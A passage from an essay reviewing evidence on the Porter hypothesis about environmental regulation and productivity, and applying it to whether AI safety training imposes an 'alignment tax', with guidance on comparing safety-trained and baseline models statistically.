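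Adding plant effects reversed the results for two pollutants. Before Greenstone and colleagues added them, regulation appeared to raise productivity by 1.0 per cent at plants that emitted particulates and to lower it by 2.1 per cent at plants that emitted carbon monoxide. With plant effects, the estimates were a loss of 1.3 per cent and a gain of 1.7 per cent, respectively. In the industries that emitted particulates, the more productive plants tended to be in nonattainment counties, while in the carbon monoxide industries, the less productive plants tended to be there. In the first calculation, these differences between plants had appeared as effects of regulation.

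The loss for all four pollutants together was 2.6 per cent. A version with more detailed controls for industry and region gave 4.4 per cent, but it needed so much computing power on the Census Bureau's machines that Greenstone and colleagues based the rest of their work on the simpler version.

### From 2.6 to 4.8 per cent

The first correction was for prices, because most plants report their revenue rather than the physical quantity they produce. If a plant makes 3 per cent less from the same inputs and charges about 3 per cent more for it, its revenue and measured productivity hardly change.

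Ready-mixed concrete is one of the few products for which the Census Bureau records both revenue and quantity. When Greenstone and colleagues measured output by revenue, the productivity of concrete plants in nonattainment counties fell by only 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. But these plants had raised their prices by 2.7 per cent, and the amount of concrete they made from given inputs had fallen by 3.3 per cent. The 3.3 per cent figure is uncertain because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, but the price rise is well established.

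For manufacturing as a whole, they used price and productivity records from 459 industries between 1958 and 2005. When an industry's productivity fell by 1 per cent, its prices rose by about 0.35 per cent, so its revenue from the same inputs fell by only 0.65 per cent. A 2.6 per cent loss of revenue therefore corresponds to a 4.0 per cent loss of output (2.6 ÷ 0.65). This assumes that a regulated plant can raise its prices as easily as a whole industry can, which is doubtful if it competes with unregulated plants in other counties.

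The second correction accounted for plants that had closed. Economists can measure productivity only at plants that still operate, and the plants that a rule harms most are the most likely to close. Regulation raised a polluting plant's chance of closing in a given year by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 3.7 per cent. Greenstone and colleagues assumed that the closed plants had worse changes in productivity than the median plant. From the closure rate and the spread of changes among the surviving plants, they estimated what the median change would have been if every plant had stayed open. This correction added 0.7 percentage points to the estimated loss.

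With both corrections, the reported total is 4.8 per cent. The rounded figures do not reproduce this exactly. Adding 0.7 to 2.6 and then dividing by 0.65 gives 5.1, while dividing 2.6 by 0.65 and then adding 0.7 gives 4.7.

The correction for closures is more doubtful. According to Greenstone and colleagues, if 6 per cent of plants close, the median of all plants lies at the 44th percentile of the survivors. But if the worst 6 of 100 plants close, 44 of the remaining 94 are below the original median, which puts it at about the 47th percentile, so the correction should be roughly half as large. The correction also counts every closure among regulated plants, although most would have happened anyway and unregulated industries lose their weakest plants too. An alternative method, which needed stronger assumptions, produced a correction three times as large. The size of the correction is uncertain,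 but the loss is still 4.0 per cent without it.

The estimated 4.8 per cent fall in productivity meant that regulation cost manufacturers about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 per cent of their profits. Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the data contradict the claim that environmental rules are "costless or even beneficial for the regulated", at least for manufacturing under the Clean Air Act. Regulators generally told these plants which equipment to install, so the result doesn't show what more flexible rules would have done.

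### The carbon monoxide exception

The 1.7 per cent gain for carbon monoxide was the only gain among the four pollutants, and Greenstone and colleagues looked for its source. They had classed an industry as a heavy polluter if it produced at least 10 per cent of industrial emissions of a pollutant. When they raised the threshold to 12 per cent, only oil refining, with 11.8 per cent, left the carbon monoxide group. The gain fell to 0.2 per cent and was no longer significant.

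Refineries gained 2.8 per cent when their county failed the carbon monoxide standard. But they also emit a lot of sulphur dioxide, and they lost 2.7 per cent when their county failed the sulphur dioxide standard. Across all the pollutants they emit, the effect of regulation on refineries was close to zero. None of the other three carbon monoxide industries had a significant gain.

The gain was also no longer statistically significant once Greenstone and colleagues allowed for good and bad periods that affect a county's plants for several years. It halved, from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent, when they took account of the county's designation in the two previous years. The starting figure differs slightly from 1.7 because they used a smaller sample for this test.

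A single industry can distort an average. Organic chemicals lost 17 per cent of its productivity, far more than any other industry, while pulp and paper gained 2.5 per cent. Weighted by output, the six industries other than organic chemicals lost an average of only about 0.7 per cent. The overall average of 2.6 per cent is still the right basis for the total cost to manufacturing, but it exaggerates the loss in a typical polluting industry.

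### Do the gains need more time?

Porter's supporters could object that a firm pays for new equipment immediately but learns to use it well only later, so a single-year study would include the expense but not the innovation that followed. Economists address this by adding lags, which relate this year's productivity to earlier years' rules as well as current ones.

Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse (2008) studied 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec and found that stricter regulation lowered productivity in the first year, but that gains appeared by the third and fourth years. This pattern follows from Porter's argument, and a study of the first year alone would have found only the loss.

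Greenstone and colleagues found that including lags had the opposite effect. Among plants in at least their third year of operation, the productivity loss from the current year's designation was 1.7 per cent, but it grew to 3.1 per cent when they added the effects of the two previous years. They suggest that plants need time to negotiate permits and install equipment, and that the equipment continues to lower productivity long after the purchase. A longer study can therefore reveal costs as well as benefits, so there is no reason to assume that it will favour the hypothesis.

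The difference may arise because the Quebec study followed sectors, whereas Greenstone and colleagues followed plants. A sector's average productivity can rise without any plant improving. For example, three plants of equal size with productivities of 80, 100 and 120 have an average of 100. If a new rule closes the least productive plant, the average rises to 110, even if the other two are no more productive than before.

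The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* provides evidence that this happens. It summarises research by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer, who used an index of how strict each country's environmental policies were and allowed three years for policy changes to take effect. They first studied ten manufacturing sectors in 17 countries between 1990 and 2009. When policy became stricter, productivity grew faster in sectors whose productivity was already close to the world's best, and it didn't fall significantly in any sector.

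The OECD then studied individual firms in 11 countries, using more than a million observations. Only the most productive fifth gained from stricter policy, while the least productive half lost. Firms far behind the leaders were also less likely to survive. The OECD concluded that the entry and exit of firms probably explain why sectors did better than most of the firms in them.

The OECD describes the results as some support for the strong version, which is reasonable if the question is whether an economy can become more productive under stricter rules. But Porter addressed his argument to firms, and most of the firms in this study did not gain. A manager whose company closes does not benefit from the higher average productivity of the companies that remain. The research also offers some support for the narrow version, since price-based policies, such as pollution taxes, were better for productivity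 than prescriptive standards.

In a later study, published in 2011, Lanoie and colleagues tried to follow the whole chain from regulation through innovation to business performance. Ambec and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study. It used an OECD survey of more than 4,000 facilities in seven industrialised countries. Lanoie and colleagues first estimated how much environmental innovation each facility would undertake given the regulation it faced. They then used this estimate, rather than the facility's actual innovation, to explain its business performance. They used two stages because profitable firms can afford more innovation, so a direct comparison might mistake a result of good performance for its cause.

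Stricter regulation led to more innovation, which improved performance. But regulation also harmed performance directly, and the innovation offset only part of that harm. Officials at Dow had said the same of their own company's savings.

The survey measured how severe managers thought the regulation was, and the manager of a struggling plant may see the same rules as harsher than the manager of a successful one. This difference in perception could account for some of the apparent direct harm. The survey also could not include facilities that had already closed, which would hide some of the harm.

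### Six errors and their likely forms in AI research

Each of the errors in these studies could also affect a comparison between AI systems or companies:

- *Looking only at survivors.* Developers have little reason to release or write about a model that safety training has spoiled, so an average over published models may leave out the largest losses.
- *Using revenue for output.* A company's sales can rise because it charges more or because its model flatters users, even if the model solves no more of their problems.
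- *Ignoring the unobserved quality of the plant.* A comparison between laboratories may credit safety measures with the effects of better data or more computing power.
- *Using compliance cost as a proxy for strictness.* A large safety budget may reflect inefficient methods and not demanding standards, so a link between budgets and model performance would reveal little about the effect of stricter safety measures.
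- *Choosing too short a time window.* A test on the day of release would miss both the problems that customers later have with a safeguard and the improvements that engineers later make to it.
- *Reporting one favourable subgroup as the rule.* If safety training raises a model's score on one benchmark out of twenty, a paper that emphasises that benchmark may present an exception as a general benefit.

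## What do the pooled results show, and do they carry over to rules for AI?

Because studies of single industries disagree, several teams of researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual formula is

pooled effect = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²),

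where xᵢ is one study's estimate, sᵢ is its standard error, and τ² measures how much the true effect varies between studies. Suppose one study finds that a rule raised productivity by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 2, and another finds that it lowered productivity by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 1. The plain average is a gain of 1.5 per cent. If the true effect is the same in both places, τ² is zero, the second study gets four times the weight of the first, and the pooled effect is zero.

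Smart Prosperity Institute's *Porter Hypothesis Meta-Analysis* (2013) argues that ordinary literature reviews have no objective criteria for weighing conflicting results. Meta-analysis solves that problem with a formula, but researchers still have to decide which studies to include. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, whose project the institute was describing, found more than 700 publications that might be relevant and used 103 in their finished analysis.

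### Effects on productivity and competitiveness

Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, examined more than 2,000 estimates from those 103 publications. The estimates varied widely in sign and significance. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. But at both levels, the most likely result was no statistically significant effect.

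Cohen and Tubb consider this pattern consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis for countries, in which strict but flexible rules lead to innovation and eventually make the country more competitive. But the pattern could also arise because a country's average productivity rises when its weakest firms close, as the OECD's research suggested, or because productive countries can afford stricter rules. The OECD adds that the national effect could be negative, because rules that keep new firms out of a market would weaken competition.

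A small study can easily miss a moderate loss, so a statistically insignificant estimate does not prove that a rule was free. But if environmental rules often paid for themselves, significant gains should be common among 2,000 estimates, and Cohen and Tubb did not find that they were.

Li, Li and Gan (2022) reached a more favourable result in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Environmental Regulations and Competitiveness*. They combined 30 studies and found an average correlation of 0.168 between regulation and competitiveness (95 per cent confidence interval 0.137 to 0.199). They mistakenly wrote that regulation accounts for 16.8 per cent of the variation in competitiveness. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is less than 3 per cent.

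Cohen and Tubb's analysis is preferable for other reasons too. Li and colleagues took one number from each study, using either the average or a single result when a study reported several. Some of the studies they pooled also measured competitiveness by "green" productivity, which gives a firm credit for polluting less. A rule that cuts pollution can raise that measure even if the firm doesn't earn or produce more. An AI developer could make the same error by counting a model's refusals of dangerous requests towards its capability score and then claiming that safety training had improved capability.

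### Effects on innovation

*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and concluded that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation, meaning innovation that reduces environmental harm. They described this as confirming the Porter hypothesis overall, but the finding supports only the weak version, because a firm can invent a better filter and still lose money on it.

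Zhang and colleagues also reported support for the narrow version, since flexible rules could foster innovation. But they found that command-and-control rules, which prescribe limits or technologies, drove innovation most consistently and effectively. This counts against the narrow version, which predicts that flexible rules work better.

Ren and Chen (2022) found something similar in 39 studies of Chinese firms. The correlation with green innovation was 0.195 for command-and-control rules and 0.122 for environmental taxes, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The ranking also depended on the kind of innovation. Command-and-control rules correlated much more strongly than taxes with cleaner production processes (0.243 against 0.056), but slightly less strongly with green research spending (0.235 against 0.260).

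Some evidence contradicts even the weak version. Sun and Zhu (2023), in *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation*, analysed 1,276 estimates from 49 studies and found that regulation had almost no influence on innovation. They took account of 41 features of the studies' designs and found that whether researchers had dealt with endogeneity helped to explain the conflicting results. Endogeneity arises when innovation also affects regulation or when something else affects both. For example, a region with many high-technology firms may innovate more and also find it easier to pass strict rules.

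The results may also differ from Zhang and colleagues' because the teams counted different things, since green innovation can grow by displacing other innovation. AI companies could similarly respond to a safety requirement by publishing more safety research and less on other topics.

Two recent reviews sorted studies by their conclusions instead of averaging their estimates. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined the 84 most cited papers from 2016 to 2022. Researchers had confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, which covers 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025, reports consistent support for both the weak and narrow versions, while support for the strong version depends on context. Both reviews find better support for the weak version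 than for the strong one, but they disagree on the narrow version. Sorting studies this way also gives careless studies the same weight as careful ones.

### Studies that never reach the average

Meta-analyses are vulnerable to publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose a rule has no effect and 200 teams test it. By chance, about five will find a significant gain and five a significant loss. If journals print mainly the gains, the pooled effect will be positive, and adding more published studies won't correct it. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) says that publication bias is prevalent across most fields and that researchers also tend to include studies that are free, easy to find or from their own discipline.

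Li and colleagues and Ren and Chen both checked for the problem and concluded that it had little effect on their results. Both relied partly on the "fail-safe N", the number of missing studies that would make the pooled result insignificant. Ren and Chen's 39 studies had a combined z-score of 26.2, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance. Adding N studies with an average result of zero would shrink the score to

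26.2 × √(39 / (39 + N)),

which falls to 1.96 when N is about 6,950. It is hard to believe that so many studies are missing.

But the calculation assumes that the missing studies average zero, whereas publication bias would tend to hide negative results. If the missing studies had an average z-score of −1, which is well short of significance, about 140 would be enough. That is still more than three for every study in the analysis, so publication bias alone may not explain the whole correlation. However, far fewer missing studies could make the correlation much smaller, and the fail-safe N doesn't measure that effect.

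Ren and Chen also tested whether the less precise studies reported larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. They found no significant relationship, but a test on 39 studies could easily miss one. They had started with 115 relevant papers, then excluded 75 that didn't meet their requirements, which included reporting statistics that could be converted to a correlation, and one more for poor quality. Li and colleagues went from 211 papers to 30. Cuts this large could distort the average even if the literature had no publication bias.

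### What happens when AI policy writers cite Porter

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses this literature to challenge the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". In the footnote, he cites Cohen and Tubb, who analysed 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness. He writes that they found strict but flexible regulation "typically raises productivity", but Cohen and Tubb's most likely result was no significant effect.

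Zhang and colleagues did analyse 58 papers, and their conclusion is much closer to Abiri's sentence, so the footnote may cite the wrong meta-analysis. If it cited theirs instead, the sentence would support the weak version, but only for green innovation.

Abiri then states the strong version, that innovation more than offsets the cost of compliance, and writes that the hypothesis "demonstrates" that regulation need not be a sacrifice. Abiri again cites Cohen and Tubb, who offer the strong version only as an interpretation of their results for countries. An earlier footnote cites Porter and van der Linde, who argued for the strong version with case studies, and a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato. Abiri summarizes the review as finding that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to cleaner technology. This supports the weak version and is good evidence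 against predictions of economic ruin, and much of Abiri's argument requires nothing more.

Abiri's other examples have problems with their baselines:

- *Electric cars.* Abiri credits California's zero-emission mandate with the rise of Tesla. But the Porter hypothesis is about the firms that had to change, and the success of a new company does not show that established carmakers gained.
- *Drug approval.* The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a better-run rule costs less than a badly run one, not that either costs less than no rule.
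- *Financial technology.* Firms in a British "sandbox", where they test products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15 per cent more funding. Firms apply to join a sandbox, whereas a binding rule applies to everyone.
- *Investor surveys.* As early evidence from AI regulation, Abiri cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth in digital assets. The survey concerned digital assets, not AI.

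Writers also change the hypothesis in other ways when they apply it to AI. Chatterjee (2023), in *Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI*, describes it as the idea that regulation may harm innovation early in an industry's life and help it later. Porter and van der Linde's argument depended on how well officials design a rule, not on the industry's age. Taken literally, Chatterjee's version would be a reason to delay rules for generative AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls thoughtful regulation the foundation of innovation and points to aviation, medicine and the harm that unregulated AI has already done. Preventing harm may be an excellent reason for a rule, but the benefit goes largely to the public and does not repay the company that complies.

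### A model in which safety rules pay

Besides the analogy with factories, there is a mathematical argument that AI rules could benefit the companies they bind. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model two companies that share revenue. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

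In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that customers pay for. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue, so each adds only 0.25 units. The table compares this outcome with three possible rules. Laufer and colleagues work through the first, second and fourth cases, and the third follows from their formulas.

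| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1, specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule in the second row makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The developer can rely on the specialist to reach 0.49, so it does no safety work and still keeps half the revenue. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of the revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety.

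When both companies face a suitable minimum, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. An informal promise could not have achieved this. If the developer voluntarily raised its contribution to 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25. The specialist's profit would rise to 0.313 but the developer's would fall to 0.125, so the developer would not go first. The rule works as a commitment device because each company can count on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple model, a small, matched increase in both minimums above the unregulated levels always benefits both companies.

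Under such a rule the alignment tax is negative for both companies, though it would be positive for a company that acted alone. The case meets Ambec and Barla's condition that there be a second market failure, because each company bears the full cost of its safety work but shares the benefit.

The gain also has limits. If the developer must reach x and the specialist 2x, each company earns x − x². This exceeds the unregulated 0.188 only when x is between 0.25 and 0.75, so a standard set too high leaves both companies worse off. More importantly, the model assumes that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, as is likely for a safeguard that blocks help with weapons, any minimum would add to the companies' costs without raising their revenue.

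Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version in which companies invest in both performance and safety. With one developer and three specialists, a minimum that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this drop in safety without reducing performance.

They suggest that the commitment effect may explain why some AI companies openly call for regulation. But companies might also support regulation because it binds others. In the table, the developer also gains from both rules that bind only the specialist, including the one that reduces safety. A developer's support for a rule is therefore better evidence of a negative tax when the rule binds the developer too.

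### Evidence from privacy law and the EU AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in 2018, has let economists study a binding digital rule. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third, not counting any benefit from greater privacy. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared young technology firms in the EU with those in the United States and found that the European firms received fewer investments and less money after the law.

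These results count strongly against the expectation that digital rules will pay for themselves. Both studies cover only the first year or two, when an innovation offset might not yet have appeared, but the loss of new apps matters because such offsets would come from new products. Privacy law is still an imperfect guide to AI safety rules, because it restricts data that many apps used to earn money, whereas a rule that made AI systems more reliable would improve something that customers buy.

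The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that sets obligations for AI systems according to their risk, offers less evidence so far. According to ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), the EU has delayed parts of it. In the article, Philip Meissner, a professor at the school, says the Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI". Obligations that have not taken effect can hardly have produced an innovation offset, although firms may already be spending money to prepare for them.

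A large dataset does not remove this difficulty. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević) uses records of 4.7 million patent applications to compare innovation before and after several EU laws, including GDPR and the AI Act. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the records cover little of the period since 2024. Surveys are quicker but less reliable. *The Hidden Cost of AI Regulations* (ACT, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. ACT is a technology trade association with an interest in the result, and companies can report what they spend on compliance more easily than what they gain from it.

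Economists polled by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago disagreed about the Act. Luis Garicano expected research and innovation to decrease in the areas the law defines as harmful, because the compliance burden is larger there. Another economist thought delayed or haphazard regulation would be worse for the technology industry than the Act. Both could be right, since Garicano was considering the burden the Act adds and the other economist was comparing the Act with worse-designed or later regulation.

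The verdict on GDPR also depends on the choice of baseline. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that without common European laws companies would face 27 different sets of national digital rules. GDPR could cost a company money compared with having no privacy law and still save it money compared with obeying 27 national ones.

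## How should two versions of a model be compared?

AI developers can copy a model exactly, train one copy with a safety measure and the other without it, and give both the same tests. If nothing else differs, the gap between the scores is the measure's performance tax. Greenstone and colleagues could compare a regulated factory with its own past and with its neighbours, but not with an identical factory that was left unregulated.

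Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, trained two copies of a small pretrained model on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. They also trained one copy on 20,000 safety examples, all in English, and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples in six languages. If the safety-trained copy writes worse Thai, the cause could be the safety content or the smaller amount of Thai training data.

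### What has to match

Developers can easily match computing power and the amount of data because they can count both, but data quality is harder to match. If experts wrote the safety answers and a cheaper contractor wrote the ordinary ones, the safety version may learn to write better for reasons unrelated to safety.

Researchers also need to tune both versions equally well. Before training, they choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model's weights, and they may spend more time tuning the method they are proposing. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found this problem in research on optimizers, the algorithms that make those changes. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. But several had used a badly tuned AdamW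 for comparison, which a better learning rate could make up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer thoroughly, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times in the largest models they trained.

Giving each version the same number of trial runs and comparing the best of each is fairer than using identical settings, because the best settings differ between methods. Wen and colleagues also found that rankings could flip late in training, so researchers should compare only finished models.

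A test can favour one version. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the starting model well below the official ones. Likely reasons included unsuitable prompts, limits that cut answers short and marking programs that missed correct answers in an unexpected format. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised a model's score on a set of school maths problems from 23 to 57 per cent by changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from its output.

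Safety training can change how a model words its answers, so researchers should check by hand that the marking program reads both versions' answers correctly. One version may also have been trained more on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes training every model on the same task examples before testing it, which removes that advantage.

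Finally, training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines things like the order in which the model sees its examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs that differed only in their seed. The spread in their accuracy invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Chance also affects a finished model's answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of nine models on small maths tests varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the seed for generating answers changed. On a 30-question test, one extra correct answer adds about 3 points.

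### Why the experiment needs a third version

Further training can raise a model's score whatever it teaches. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but gave it rewards at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. If this had been safety training, a developer who compared only the scores before and after might have reported a large negative tax.

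Researchers disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out three explanations. The training algorithm may have amplified a useful habit the model already had, reasoning in computer code. The model may have seen the test, since it could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Or the effect may depend on how strong the starting model is. Chandak and colleagues also questioned the starting scores. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer test. A claim of negative tax is therefore more convincing if it holds in several model families and on benchmarks newer than the models.

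The remedy is to train a neutral version, which gets as much extra training as the safety version but on data unrelated to safety. Then

safety − start = (neutral − start) + (safety − neutral),

where each word stands for that version's score. Suppose the starting model scores 70, the neutral version 73 and the safety version 72. The safety version has gained 2 points, but extra training accounts for plus 3 and the safety content for minus 1.

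*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used a control version to test whether training a model on documents about good behaviour, before post-training, changes how it later behaves. The models chose crews for fictional trading voyages. One version was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and the control on the same amount of unrelated text. All versions were then trained on examples of the task. When those examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the control version learned those five just as well as the charter version did. Without the control, the researchers could have attributed this learning to the documents instead of the examples.

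Testing a prediction that companies will adopt the measure voluntarily requires a fourth version, trained on the developer's best capability data, because a version trained on unrelated text is easy to outperform. If that text is poor, it could even damage the model trained on it and make the safety version look good by contrast, so the comparison should still include the starting model.

### Choosing a baseline from existing models

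Researchers who can't afford to train matched versions have to use a model somebody else made. The four common choices all distort the result.

Comparing a safety-trained model with its pretrained version repeats AE Studio's error with GPT-4, which was to attribute the effects of the rest of post-training to safety. Yoon and colleagues add that pretrained models often fail to hold a coherent conversation, which makes comparisons between the two versions' answers very noisy.

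An instruction-tuned model can answer questions, but its developer has usually given it some safety training already. If researchers add more and measure the change, their result leaves out the tax from the original safety training. Sun and colleagues define the tax against the pretrained model, but they ran their experiments on released instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, so they measured the effect of additional safety training. An instruction-tuned model is a good baseline only if its training data contained no safety examples.

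A helpful-only model works as a baseline if the developer made it with the same recipe as the finished model and replaced only the safety data. Companies seldom release helpful-only models, and Yoon and colleagues point out that companies typically build them for adversarial testing. Such a model may have had extra training in complying with harmful requests, which adds a difference unrelated to the safety measure, or it may retain some safety training, in which case the comparison misses part of the tax.

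Outsiders can also compare an open model with a copy whose refusals have been removed. This takes little compute, but the copy may keep other effects of safety training, such as lost knowledge or a more cautious style, and the measured tax then excludes them. Removing refusals may also damage the copy, which makes the safety-trained model look better by comparison. Both errors bias the result towards a negative tax. Repairing the damage with more training introduces another confound.

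Yoon and colleagues used refusal-free copies for their main study and checked that removing refusals hadn't harmed other languages much more than English. That was enough to test whether the tax is larger for some users than others, which was their question, but it would not be enough to establish the total tax. They measured the tax as the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the answer from the model without safety training, so 50 per cent means no preference. In one case, Chinese, their matched pair gave 41.5 per cent, a negative tax, while a Qwen3 model compared with its refusal-free copy gave 55.6 per cent, a positive one. The models also differed in size and safety training, so the baseline may not be the only reason for the difference.

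### A score that rises because the model answers less

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 harmless questions right. After safety training, it declines 100 of them and gets 640 of the other 900 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70 to 71.1 per cent, but the share of all questions it gets right falls from 70 to 64 per cent. A developer could therefore report either a negative tax of 1.1 points or a positive tax of 6 points from the same answers. The apparent gain arises because the model declined questions it was less likely to get right.

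Counting every question is the right default, but a user may prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, the original model scores 700 − 300c and the safety-trained one 640 − 260c. The safety-trained model is better only if c is greater than 1.5, that is, if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in medicine but not in a quiz. The researcher should choose c before seeing the results.

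*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compares published post-training stages of OLMo-32B on 29 sensitive survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa. Refusals rose from 9.3 to 18.6 to 35.7 per cent across the stages. The answers the model did give moved slightly closer to those of people in the region, from 0.60 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If each refusal counts as zero, the score falls from 0.54 to 0.43. The later stages also taught the model things other than safety, so safety training may not explain the whole change.

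### How many questions are enough?

Two versions of a model agree on most questions, and the difference between their scores depends only on those where one is right and the other wrong. If they disagree in this way on a share d of n questions, and the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about

√(d / n).

With disagreement on 10 per cent of 1,000 questions, this is √(0.1 / 1,000), or 1 point. The safety version might be the only one to get 55 questions right and the other version the only one to get another 45 right, for a bonus of 1 point. The 95 per cent interval then runs from a tax of about 1 point to a bonus of about 3. A test of this size cannot tell a bonus of 1 point from a tax of 1 point. To narrow the interval to half a point either side, the researcher needs

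n = 1.96² × 0.1 / 0.005²,

or about 15,400 questions.

These figures assume that the researcher compares the versions question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the researcher compared only the overall scores, and both were around 70 per cent, the same precision would require about four times as many questions. Asking each question several times also improves precision. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

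Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the usual estimate. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

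A longer test does not reduce the variation caused by chance in training. Suppose that a model's score varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even with unlimited questions, the difference between one run of each version would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to half a point either side would take about 31 runs of each version. This is feasible for small models but far too expensive for the largest, so most evidence for small bonuses will come from small models. Such bonuses may not survive in larger models, given the shrinking speed-ups that Wen and colleagues reported.

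Researchers can check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. If the procedure shows a bonus in this comparison, it is faulty.

### Showing that a measure costs nothing

A developer may make only the weaker claim that safety training left the model as capable as before. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, failing to find a significant difference does not establish this, because the test may have been too small to detect one.

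An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 1 point. One test must then rule out a tax of 1 point or more, and a second must rule out a bonus of 1 point or more. Both tests succeed when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and +1.

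A test needs about 8,600 questions to give two equal models an 80 per cent chance of passing when they disagree on 10 per cent of questions and the margin is 1 point. Singh's formula gives about 6,200 for the same chance, but that many questions gives only a 60 per cent chance, because the formula does not account for equal models failing by chance on either side of the margin.

A claim of negative tax requires the whole interval for the difference between the two versions to lie above zero. A gain can meet this requirement and still be too small to matter. For example, an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 shows a real gain, but a negligible one if the researcher set the smallest difference that matters above 0.8.

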